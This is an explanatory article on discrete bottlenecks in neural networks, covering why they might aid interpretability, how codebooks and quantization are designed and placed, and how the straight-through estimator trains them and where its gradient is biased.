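# Discrete bottlenecks in neural networks: how they are trained and whether they aid interpretability

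## What a discrete bottleneck is and why it might make a network easier to read

A discrete bottleneck is a point in a neural network where everything passed on must be one of a finite set of symbols, or a combination of them. The symbols may be bits, words or entries in a learned list. Elsewhere the network uses continuous numbers, such as 0.52 or −3.7, which can take any value in a range. Engineers use discrete bottlenecks to compress data and to connect the parts of larger systems. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks reach their outputs, also hope that a network will be easier for people to read if what passes through it comes in countable pieces.

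A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in that list is a neuron. Training sets the weights, also called parameters. The forward pass computes the output from the input, and a loss function then measures how wrong the output is as a single number. The backward pass works from the loss back towards the input and computes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, and the procedure for finding them is backpropagation. Training repeats the two passes many times, each time moving the parameters a little in the direction that lowers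 the loss.

Nothing in this procedure requires the activations to make sense to a person, and mostly they do not.

### Why neurons are hard to read

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes an ambitious hope for the field: reading a network as one reads a computer program. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) compare the parameters to the compiled program and the activations to its variables. A line of code means little to a reader who does not know what its variables stand for. The work would be long but straightforward if each neuron stood for one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron that Elhage, Hume and colleagues describe responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws.

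The usual explanation is superposition. A feature here means any property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image, though a stricter definition has proved hard to find. We can picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a feature as a direction in that space. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, but an active feature then makes others look slightly active too. This interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one input.

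Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in a small network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. There is evidence that real models resemble this toy network in this respect. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, analysed four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all of them. Such models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) in at most a few thousand dimensions. Polysemantic neurons are therefore, as *From Approximation to Emergence*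 (2026) puts it, not necessarily a training failure, and we should not expect better training alone to remove them.

### A bottleneck of three bits

A discrete bottleneck changes the form of a network's activations. In one common design, the network learns a list of vectors, called a codebook, and replaces the continuous vector at the bottleneck with the nearest vector in the codebook. This replacement is called vector quantization, and each vector in the codebook is called a code. A simpler design uses bits instead of a codebook.

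Imagine a spam filter cut into two halves. The first half reads a message and emits three bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃. The second half receives these bits and nothing else. It has two neurons,

h₁ = max(0, b₁ + b₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, b₃ − b₁),

and it flags the message if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 0.5. Few readers will see at once what this does. But three bits allow only 2³ = 8 inputs, so one can try them all.

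| b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | h₁ | h₂ | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The verdict copies b₂ when b₁ is on and b₃ when b₁ is off, so the second half is an if-then-else rule. The table would have been just as short if the second half had contained a million neurons, but no such table would be possible if the three bits were continuous numbers. *LogicNets* (2020), a method for turning networks into fast circuits, relies on the fact that a table of 2^X rows reproduces any unit with X input bits, whatever goes on inside it.

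The table is exact, but it doesn't explain the network's decisions until we know what the bits mean. Suppose someone looks through many messages and concludes that b₁ marks a link, b₂ an unknown sender and b₃ a request for money. The rule then makes sense: a message with a link is spam if the sender is unknown, and a message without one is spam if it asks for money. But these interpretations come from studying the first half of the network, and they could be wrong even though the table is correct.

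### Three senses of "interpretable"

The example mixes several meanings of "interpretability". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that the term covers several distinct ideas, including simulatability (a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time) and decomposability (each part has an intuitive explanation). In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa et al. (2026) still call the concept ill-defined and use the same division. For discrete bottlenecks, it helps to separate three senses, because each needs its own kind of evidence.

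- **A unit can be described.** Someone can state when b₁ is on, and the statement holds for messages not used in forming it. This is close to Lipton's decomposability.
- **A decision can be traced.** For a given message, someone can follow the steps from the bits to the verdict, and these are the steps the network really took.
- **A person can predict the network better.** People who have the labels and the table guess the filter's verdicts on new messages more accurately than people who lack them. Only an experiment with people can establish this.

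A network can become easier to read in one sense but not the others. We can trace the last step of the spam filter exactly even if nobody can describe b₂. People might also have good descriptions of a network's ten thousand codes and still be no better at predicting what the network does.

### The arguments for discreteness

The simplest argument is that a finite set of symbols can be listed, so a person can take each symbol in turn, collect the inputs that activate it, and look for what they share. Symbols can also be compared across inputs. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that two video clips that produce the same symbol should be alike in some respect, and that a statistical test can refute this. The paper also treats the sequence of symbols as a complete record of what passed through the bottleneck. That is correct, but the record covers all of the network's reasoning at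 that point only if no other path bypasses the bottleneck.

A second argument is that weak activations are ambiguous. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023), which puts codebooks inside language models, observes that no feature in a continuous vector is ever truly off. An activation of 0.52 could mean that the network is unsure whether the feature is present, or that the feature is present but faint. One number can also carry several distinctions. In the paper's example, a later layer compares x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7. The first is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2, so the layer can treat low, medium and high values as three separate signals. A code, by contrast, is a vector of fixed size that is either added in full or contributes exactly zero.

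Some evidence suggests that weak activations carry hidden content. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual non-linear function with one that shrinks small activations when larger ones are present. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of neurons for which human judges quickly found a plausible meaning rose from about 35% to about 60%. But the change hurt performance until the team added a normalization step, which scales small vectors back up. One author then sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to fall on unrelated text after the normalization step than before it. This is limited evidence, since the check was informal and the author knew which examples were which, but it fits the idea that the network was passing other features through in small activations.

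Discreteness also makes experiments simpler. To test whether a code's label correctly describes its effect, a researcher can replace the code with another, rerun the rest of the network and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the spam filter, this means flipping b₁ and reading off a different row. A continuous vector can also be altered, but the researcher has to choose how much to change it, and some choices may produce a vector unlike any the network normally processes. Swapping codes is the most direct way to trace decisions, because it shows what a code causes as well as what it correlates with.

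The last argument concerns quantity: less information passes, so there is less to explain. Tamkin and colleagues calculate how much. If a bottleneck activates *k* codes out of a codebook of *C*, and their order does not matter, the number of possible messages is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *C*. The capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that number, rounded up:

capacity = ⌈log₂ (C choose k)⌉

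There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 8 codes from 10,000, so the choice can carry 91 bits. A vector of 1,024 activations, each stored at a coarse 4 bits, can carry 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 bits.

| What passes | Maximum bits |
|---|---|
| 1 code from 10,000 | 14 |
| 8 codes from 10,000 | 91 |
| 100 codes from 10,000 | 804 |
| 1,024 activations at 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 activations at 16 bits each | 16,384 |

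The 45-fold gap between 91 and 4,096 bits applies to a single codebook. The largest language model in *Codebook Features* has 16 attention heads per layer (parallel units that move information between words), each with its own codebook. At 8 codes per head, a layer can pass 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits per token, roughly a third of the 4,096 bits.

A narrower channel is also not automatically easier to read. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) made the parts of several networks exchange discrete codes, partly by analogy with human language, and found that the networks generalized better. This improvement in performance doesn't show whether people could read the codes.

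### The arguments against

The first difficulty is the number of possible combinations. The eight-row table was short because there were only three bits. With 20 bits, as *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) notes, it has 1,048,576 rows, and with 8 codes from 10,000 it would be too long for anyone to write down. Real data use only some of the combinations, though often still too many. In *ISBC*, Iacus and Qi (2026) trained a network to summarize 127,600 news items in 16 bits each, with about six bits on at a time. Of the 65,536 possible combinations, 12,174 occurred, 4,445 of them only once. But the 422 most common combinations covered half the collection, so a patient reader could make some progress.

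All this matters less if each code keeps its meaning regardless of which codes appear with it, but a code's meaning can depend on the others. Codes 1 and 2 together might stand for happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together stand for cars, so a list of what each code means on its own would mislead. Tamkin and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that their network can't easily form elaborate combinations, because it picks codes by simple similarity to the incoming vector. That is a reason to expect fewer such combinations, but it doesn't rule them out. Lipton warned about older methods that a long enough list of rules can be harder to understand than a compact neural network, and the same applies here.

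Training produces a code because it lowers the loss, and does not label what the code means. In Iacus and Qi's work, even the numbering of the bits is arbitrary, so bit 5 in one training run has no particular relation to bit 5 in the next. A code may cover several unrelated features, just as a neuron may, and a Stanford AI Lab summary of *Codebook Features* says that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance. A single on-off code also cannot express degree, such as whether a review is mildly or furiously negative, so the network has to spread that information over several codes.

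The hardest objection to answer is that a discrete bottleneck may move complexity elsewhere rather than remove it. Suppose the bottleneck in the spam filter were one bit wide and sat just before the output. The second half would reduce to a two-row table, which would be easy to read but useless, because all the computation would have happened in the first half. Complexity can also move within the bottleneck itself. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) suspect that this happened when they forced features to be either zero or one in sparse autoencoders and similar add-on networks, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Some features then fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. What a readable bottleneck reveals about the rest of the network therefore depends on where it sits and how much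 computation remains on either side.

### Why ordinary training fails

Even someone persuaded by the arguments in favour has to train the thing, and backpropagation breaks down at a discrete choice. Let the first half of the spam filter compute a number a = w × x from an input x and a parameter w, and let b₁ be 1 if a is above zero and 0 otherwise. To find how the loss L depends on w, backpropagation uses the chain rule, which multiplies the rates of change along the path:

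∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂b₁ × ∂b₁/∂a × ∂a/∂w

If x = 2 and w = 0.15, then a = 0.3 and b₁ = 1. Raising w to 0.16 moves a to 0.32, but b₁ is still 1, so the middle factor, ∂b₁/∂a, is zero. Even if b₁ should be 0 and ∂L/∂b₁ = 5, the gradient for w is 5 × 0 × 2 = 0, and w is not corrected. The same is true for every value of a except zero, where the step has no finite slope. Vector quantization has the same problem, because a slight change to a vector almost never changes which codebook entry is nearest. The second half of the network can still learn, since its parameters come after the step, but the first half keeps its initial parameters.

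Early artificial neurons had hard thresholds, which researchers replaced with smooth functions so that they could train networks by backpropagation (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013, *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*). A discrete bottleneck deliberately reintroduces a hard threshold, and with it the old training problem.

One way to recover a useful slope is to make the bit random. Let b₁ be on with probability p, where p rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as a increases (the standard choice is the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ)). If L(1) and L(0) are the losses with the bit on and off, the average loss is p × L(1) + (1 − p) × L(0). Its slope with respect to a is

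p(1 − p) × [L(1) − L(0)],

which is zero only if the bit makes no difference to the loss. The catch is the cost. An exact answer requires the loss for every setting of all the bits together, which means 8 runs of the second half for three bits and more than a million for twenty. Beyond toy sizes, training depends on a gradient estimator, a rule that supplies an approximate gradient where the exact one is zero, undefined or too costly to compute.

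## Choosing the kind, the place and the size of the bottleneck

The spam filter had three bits between its two halves. The designer of a real network's bottleneck has to decide what kind of symbols it uses, which part of the network must use them, and how many there should be. These choices affect how well the network trains and what someone inspecting it can later learn.

### The kind of symbol

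In each design, the layers before the bottleneck compute a continuous vector z = (z₁, …, z_d), and a forward rule turns it into symbols. In the table, argmax and argmin give the positions of the largest and smallest numbers, and e₁, e₂, … are the codebook vectors.

| Kind | Forward rule | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| Binary units | bᵢ = 1 if zᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | 2^d |
| Three-level units | bᵢ = zᵢ rounded to −1, 0 or +1 | 3^d |
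| One choice out of K | k = argmaxⱼ zⱼ; pass on a 1 in place k and 0 elsewhere | K |
| Nearest-vector lookup | k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖; pass on eₖ | K |
| Finite scalar quantization | ẑᵢ = round(f(zᵢ)), with Lᵢ levels | L₁ × L₂ × … × L_d |
| Grouped codes | cut z into G segments; look up each among L vectors | L^G |
| Summed codes | add up the k codes most similar to z, out of C | C choose k |
| Residual codes | look up z, then what the first code missed, and so on M times | K^M |

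Binary units are the simplest kind. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) preferred three levels because a reader can interpret them as negative, zero or positive influence. The usual squashing function, tanh, is steep around zero, so units seldom settle on the middle level. Koul and colleagues replaced it with 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around zero.

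A bottleneck that makes a single choice out of K gives the reader a plain list of K symbols. Nearest-vector lookup does too, but it selects the code closest to the input vector, so each code stands for a region of the vector space.

Finite scalar quantization uses no learned codebook. In *Finite Scalar Quantization*, Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023) describe a network that first limits each coordinate to a fixed range and then rounds it to a whole number. For instance, when the number of levels L is odd, the limiting function can be f(z) = ⌊L/2⌋ × tanh(z). With three coordinates and three levels, the vector (0.2, −1.5, 0.9) becomes (0.20, −0.91, 0.72) and then (0, −1, 1), one of 27 possible codes. They recommend at least five levels per coordinate, so 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 codes can replace a codebook of 1,024. Because the levels are ordered, one coordinate can express degree, which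 an on-off code cannot do. But the rule does not require a coordinate to represent a single property of the input.

Which kind of bottleneck loses the least information depends on how well the codebook trains. In Mentzer and colleagues' 2023 image experiments, results with nearest-vector lookup got worse beyond about a thousand codes, while finite scalar quantization kept improving and used nearly all of its codes. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same encoder and 65,536 states for every method. Plain lookup used 0.2% of its codes and had a squared error of 0.422, against 0.272 for finite scalar quantization. Lookup with newer training methods had the lowest error, 0.201. This agrees with theory, because any grid of levels is also a possible codebook, so the best codebook can't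 do worse than the best grid, and it can put its codes where the data lie. The 2023 result therefore reflected the difficulty of training a codebook. Neither comparison tested whether people could read the codes.

Several codes used together give a large capacity with few stored vectors. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) describes the activity of 18,080 genes in a cell with eight residual codes, each from a codebook of 256. That gives 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, combinations from only 2,048 stored vectors. But each later code describes what the earlier ones missed, so it may mean little to a reader without them. In grouped codes, each segment of the vector has its own lookup, and its code doesn't depend on the others.

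### The place, and the routes around it

A bottleneck constrains only the information that passes through it. This is easiest to check when there is just one bottleneck. In *Probing the Latent World*, it sits between a trained model and the language model that interprets it, so the language model receives only the information encoded in the symbols.

Another natural place for the bottleneck is the memory that a recurrent network carries from one step of a sequence to the next. Koul and colleagues discretized this memory in networks that play Atari games. They also had to discretize the observation the network receives at each step, because otherwise continuous values would feed into every update of the memory.

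Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to seal. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, and every component reads from it and adds to it. In the formula that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives for one block, leaving out normalization,

h_after = h_before + A(h_before) + F(h_before + A(h_before)),

where A is the sum of what the attention heads write and F is what the feedforward block writes. (A feedforward block is a set of neurons that works on each position separately.) Tamkin and colleagues placed codebooks on the heads, on the feedforward blocks or on both, and left the stream itself intact because deep networks are hard to train without it. If only the heads have codebooks, A is a sum of codes but F is still continuous. A later layer can then use information that appears in no code.

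Such a model is still partly readable. Only attention heads move information between positions, so their codes record everything that one word's position received from the others, but not what the feedforward blocks then did with it. Codebooks on both components record both, though the residual stream then holds a sum of many codes from many layers.

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) instead keeps the routes apart by splitting the residual stream into two, one written by attention and the other by feedforward blocks. It also limits how far attention heads can mix their information. In a model of 29 million parameters, making the heads fully independent raised the loss by 8%, and a milder restriction raised it by 2.5%. The streams remain continuous, but a reader can tell which kind of component wrote to each.

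### Discrete messages and noise

Bottlenecks can also sit between the modules of a network. The best-known argument for this is in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (2021), which used grouped codes with one codebook shared by all modules. It argued that discrete messages help with generalization and noise because a message that varies slightly around one code is still received as that code, much as people who picture different cats can all use the word "cat".

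Liu and colleagues turned this into two theorems about the gap between the average loss on n training examples and the expected loss on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

α √[(G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n] with discrete messages, and

α √[(m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n] + ςR/√n with continuous ones.

Here m is the length of the message vector, α the largest possible loss, R a limit on the size of the vector, and ς a measure of how sharply the rest of the network reacts to small changes. The last term accounts for noise and disappears when messages are discrete. The paper's illustration has m around 100,000, G = 15 and L = 30. If we also assume 10,000 examples, α = 1 and δ = 0.05, the discrete limit is about 0.05. The first term of the continuous limit alone is about 7.7, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

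The theorems show less than this contrast suggests. Both give upper limits, so a looser limit doesn't prove that continuous messages generalize worse. They also take the codebook as fixed and cover the loss from one possible message at a time. Noise that pushes a vector across the border between two codes still changes the message.

In the experiments, discretization raised the accuracy of transformers answering questions about relations between two objects in an image from 76% to 88% with eight segments, but only to 80.5% with one. Networks predicting movement in eight Atari games improved on average in every game. The paper reports six of these gains as significant, though only five of its p-values are below 0.05. Discretizing the messages worked better than discretizing the modules' inputs or internal updates.

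A follow-up by Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022), *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, let the network set G and L for each input, with a penalty proportional to G ln L. This beat a fixed bottleneck in seven of eight prediction tasks. But on the game MsPacman, the continuous network scored 0.152, the fixed bottleneck 0.135 and the adaptive ones below 0.06, so some tasks seem to need information that discretization removes.

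*Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) achieved much stronger generalization with a design that also kept information from bypassing the bottleneck. It trained networks to imitate classic algorithms on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. Every node and edge had to be in one of a few states after each step. A separate channel carried continuous quantities such as edge lengths, which could break ties between equally important edges but could not enter a state. After training on graphs of at most 16 nodes, the networks made no errors on graphs of 1,600 nodes. On shortest paths at that size, the better of two ordinary networks got 84.5% of nodes right but did not get any whole graph right. Without the discretization, the new design did no better than the ordinary networks. However, training supplied the correct state at every step, so the network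 did not have to discover its symbols.

*Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) applies the noise argument to security, using a codebook to defend against small changes that an attacker makes to the input to mislead a network.

### Sampled codes and trained networks

The rules in the table always give the same code for the same vector. A network can instead draw its code at random, with closer codes more likely. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026), for example, makes the probability of code k proportional to e^(−‖z − eₖ‖²). Sampling lets training try codes that a strict lookup would ignore and makes the average loss change smoothly, as with the random bit in the spam filter.

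However, someone reading sampled codes may see different codes for the same input on different runs. A common compromise is to sample only during training. *NDVQ* (2024), an audio compressor, represents each code as a distribution of vectors around a mean. It samples from that distribution during training and uses the mean afterwards. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova likewise trained with Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to random choice, and then switched to argmax. Sampling isn't always better, as Liu and colleagues found in 2021 when plain nearest-vector lookup outperformed Gumbel-softmax.

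The builder must also decide when to add the bottleneck. Koul and colleagues couldn't train good discrete networks for Atari from scratch, so they trained an ordinary network first. They then trained small autoencoders (networks that compress a vector and rebuild it) to pass its memory and observations through units that each take one of three values. They inserted the autoencoders into the network and, if the score dropped, trained the whole network further to match the original's choices. The final network matched or nearly matched the original's score in four of six games. In Breakout the score fell from 773 to at most 423, partly because the new network never pressed the button that continues the game after the first board is cleared. That situation was rare in the data, so the autoencoders reproduced it badly.

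Tamkin and colleagues also found it better to start from a trained network. On an artificial task with 100 hidden states, 96% of the steps their network generated were valid when they started from a trained model, and 52% when they started from random parameters. The first network had more training overall, which may explain part of the gap. Freezing the trained model and fitting only the codebooks gave 58%, which suggests that the rest of the network has to adapt. Adding codebooks to a trained network is the obvious way to explain that network, but the more it adapts, the less its codes reveal about the original.

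### How many codes for 100 states?

The same artificial task shows how to choose the bottleneck's size. A machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and moves from each state to one of ten randomly assigned successors. A four-layer transformer reads the numbers digit by digit and predicts the next digit.

To distinguish 100 states, the bottleneck needs at least seven bits (128 combinations), five three-level units (243), three five-level coordinates (125) or a codebook of 100 vectors. Two grouped codebooks of ten vectors each would also be enough, perhaps with one code for each digit. But one code per state is easier to read, because states 51 and 52 have unrelated successors and a reader would learn little about the machine's next state from a code for "starts with 5".

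Yet 100 codes are too few, because halfway through a number the network must remember both the previous state and the digit it has just read, and this machine allows 686 such pairs. A codebook that serves both positions needs 100 + 686 = 786 codes to give each situation its own code. Tamkin and colleagues gave each codebook 10,000 codes and let one be active at a time. The feedforward codebooks in the four layers used 11, 1,027, 943 and 247 of them. The first layer's codes mostly marked single digits, and the middle layers used fairly close to 786 codes. Later in the network, situations with similar predictions tended to share a code.

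With too few codes, a network has to give the same code to states with different futures. Suppose two equally common states share a code but have no successors in common, and the network predicts the next step from the code alone. The best it can do is mix the two states' successors, so half the steps it generates from either state will be invalid. A tight bottleneck can also make the result harder to interpret. Koul and colleagues trained networks to recognize strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states. With 16 three-level units, the network's behaviour reduced to exactly those four. With eight units, the network was 96% accurate and its behaviour reduced to 115 states, even though eight units allow 6,561 combinations, far more than the four needed.

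Too many codes can split one state into several. Recognizing strings made only of 1s takes two states, but Koul and colleagues' networks used 13 combinations with eight units and 28 with sixteen. Extra codes can also let a network learn a solution that doesn't generalize. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, without supervising each step. The algorithm needs only two node states and two edge states. Networks with k node states tended to use them to record the distance from the start, and failed on nodes more than k steps away. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova therefore recommend using the fewest states that still give perfect results on varied test graphs.

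However, a larger codebook can help training. Tamkin and colleagues got worse accuracy when they started with fewer codes, even though most codes in the larger codebooks ended up unused. A large codebook is not enough on its own, though. With one active code out of 10,000 on both heads and feedforward blocks, only 64% of generated steps were valid, against 97% without codebooks. Reaching 96% took 128 active codes out of 20,000, and a reader would struggle to interpret that many at once. Codebooks of 2,000 on the heads alone also reached 96%, with one active code each. For this task, it is therefore sensible to start with about 2,000 codes per head and then count the codes in use, provided it is acceptable for the feedforward blocks to remain continuous.

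## The straight-through estimator: how it works and where it goes wrong

The straight-through estimator keeps the hard choice in the forward pass and replaces its slope with that of a smooth function in the backward pass. It takes about as much computation as ordinary backpropagation and often works well. It is also biased, so even the average of many estimates can differ from the true gradient, and sometimes the estimate points in the wrong direction.

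In the spam filter, b₁ should have been 0, but the step function's slope of zero made the gradient 5 × 0 × 2 = 0, so w stayed at 0.15. The simplest straight-through estimator replaces that slope with 1, which makes the gradient 5 × 1 × 2 = 10. If each training step subtracts a hundredth of the gradient from w, and the 5 stays the same, w falls to 0.05 and then to −0.05, which makes a = w × x negative and sets b₁ to 0.

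### From the perceptron to a named method

*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) traces the straight-through estimator to the perceptron, a classifier that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1957. A perceptron outputs a bit through a hard threshold. When the bit is wrong, the learning rule adds a multiple of the input to the weights or subtracts one from them. Backpropagation with a squared error would give the same rule if the threshold had a slope of 1.

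Geoffrey Hinton described a version for random binary units in a 2012 lecture. The forward pass outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is the output of a sigmoid. The backward pass uses the sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p), because "we pretend that we've transmitted the real valued probability", as Hinton put it. A year later Bengio and colleagues named the method and credited Hinton, but they described a threshold that the backward pass treats as the identity function, with a slope of 1. They also tried multiplying by the sigmoid's slope and got worse results.

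Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2020), in *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks*, point out that many later papers swap the attributions of the two versions. According to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), some authors use the name "straight-through estimator" for a crude constant slope and others for an estimator derived from probabilities.

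Bengio and colleagues tested the straight-through estimator on handwritten digits, in a network where 2,000 gates switched hidden units on or off, with about 10% on at a time. The straight-through version misclassified 1.39% of test images, the lowest error of the seven networks compared. Ordinary ReLU gates gave 1.60%, and binary gates trained with an unbiased estimator gave 1.89%. The experiment was small, but it showed that a biased estimator could outperform an unbiased one.

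### The algorithm line by line

For a single choice out of n options, the procedure is:

1. Compute a score θᵢ for each option and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, πᵢ = e^θᵢ / (e^θ₁ + … + e^θₙ).
2. Draw one option with these probabilities and write it as a vector D, with a 1 in the chosen place and 0 elsewhere.
3. Pass on π + sg(D − π).
4. Run the rest of the network, compute the loss and backpropagate as usual.

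The stop-gradient function sg, which is built into deep-learning software, returns its input unchanged in the forward pass and has a slope of zero in the backward pass. In the forward pass, line 3 gives π + D − π = D, so the rest of the network receives a hard choice. In the backward pass, the bracketed term counts as a constant, so only the slope of π remains. The general form is z + sg(ẑ − z), where ẑ is the hard value and z is its smooth stand-in. In vector quantization, for example, ẑ is the nearest code and z is the vector it replaces.

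Suppose the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the draw picks the second option, and backpropagation gives the loss slopes of (2, −1, 0) with respect to the three entries of D. The average slope, weighted by probability, is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7. The gradient for each score is its probability times the difference found by subtracting this average from its slope, so the gradients are 0.65, −0.51 and −0.14. Training lowers the first score and raises the other two, although the network tried only the second option. The method is efficient because one run gives information about untried options, but that information is an extrapolation and may be wrong.

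The variants differ mainly in the slope they use.

| Variant | Forward pass | Slope in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | threshold or random bit | 1 everywhere |
| Clipped identity | sign of a | 1 if a is between −1 and 1, otherwise 0 |
| Sigmoid slope | random bit with p = sigmoid(a) | p(1 − p) |
| Tanh slope | sign of a | 1 − tanh²(a) |
| Triangular slope | sign of a | highest at a = 0, falling in a straight line on both sides |
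| Softmax slope | one option out of n | πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) for an option's own score, −πᵢπⱼ for another's |

Hubara and colleagues introduced the clipped identity, which Shekhovtsov and Yanush call the de facto standard for networks with binary activations. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) explains that clipping sets the gradient to zero outside the valid range because the forward pass has saturated there and a nonzero gradient would not match what the network does. However, a unit pushed outside the range on every input receives no gradient and cannot return by itself.

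Small implementation details matter. If a bit takes the values −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, the two values are twice as far apart, so the slope needs a factor of 2. Shekhovtsov and Yanush found that an earlier paper had left this factor out. When they repeated its experiment with an autoencoder for handwritten digits, training loss was clearly higher without the factor at all three learning rates they tried.

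### One bit with an exact answer

A standard test problem with a single bit shows the bias. Let b be 1 with probability p = sigmoid(θ) and 0 otherwise, and let the loss be (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.3025 if b = 1 and 0.2025 if b = 0, so it is best to always output 0.

The average loss is 0.2025 + 0.1p, and the formula for a random bit, p(1 − p) × [L(1) − L(0)], gives the exact gradient:

0.1 · p(1 − p).

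This is always positive, so exact training keeps lowering θ and p approaches 0.

The straight-through estimator with the sigmoid slope instead takes the derivative of the loss at the bit actually drawn, 2(b − 0.45), and multiplies it by p(1 − p). The derivative is 1.1 when b = 1 and −0.9 when b = 0, so the average estimate is

[1.1p − 0.9(1 − p)] · p(1 − p) = 2(p − 0.45) · p(1 − p).

| p | Exact gradient | Average straight-through gradient |
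|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.45 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | −0.080 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | −0.038 |

The two gradients agree at p = 0.5. Below 0.45 the average straight-through gradient has the wrong sign, and at p = 0.2 it is also five times too large. Training therefore pushes p towards 0.45 from both sides, and p settles around that value, where the average loss is 0.2475 instead of the minimum of 0.2025. Single estimates at p = 0.45 are either 0.272 or −0.223, so p keeps jittering. Averaging more samples would remove the jitter, but p would still settle at 0.45.

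The value 0.45 minimizes the loss the network would have if it could pass on the number p itself. That loss is (p − 0.45)², and the formula 2(p − 0.45) · p(1 − p) is exactly its gradient. A continuous output of 0.45 would bring the loss to zero, but a bit can only be 0 or 1.

Using the identity slope doesn't help, because the average estimate is then 2(p − 0.45), which also changes sign at p = 0.45. The example contradicts a remark by Bengio and colleagues that the estimator has the right sign when there is only one layer of binary units.

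In this case, choosing the more likely bit after training would still give the better one, because p = 0.45 rounds to 0. But Shekhovtsov and Yanush repeat an example from Tokui and Sato where this doesn't help, with the loss b − sin(2πb). The loss is 0 at b = 0 and 1 at b = 1, but its derivative at both points is 1 − 2π, or about −5.3. Every estimate therefore has the wrong sign, and training drives p to 1, the worse choice.

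### Where the bias comes from

Liu and colleagues proved what the estimator computes on average. Let Iᵢ be the vector for option i and f the loss as a function of the vector passed on. The true gradient is

∇ = Σᵢ f(Iᵢ) · dπᵢ/dθ.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their slopes sum to 0, and subtracting the same number from every f(Iᵢ) changes nothing. Subtracting the average loss, Σⱼ πⱼ f(Iⱼ), gives

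∇ = Σᵢ Σⱼ πⱼ [f(Iᵢ) − f(Iⱼ)] · dπᵢ/dθ.

We can read this as drawing option j and asking how the loss would have differed under each other option i. The network has not run those options, but backpropagation supplies the slope of the loss at Iⱼ, written f′(Iⱼ), from which one can extrapolate in a straight line:

f(Iᵢ) − f(Iⱼ) ≈ f′(Iⱼ) · (Iᵢ − Iⱼ).

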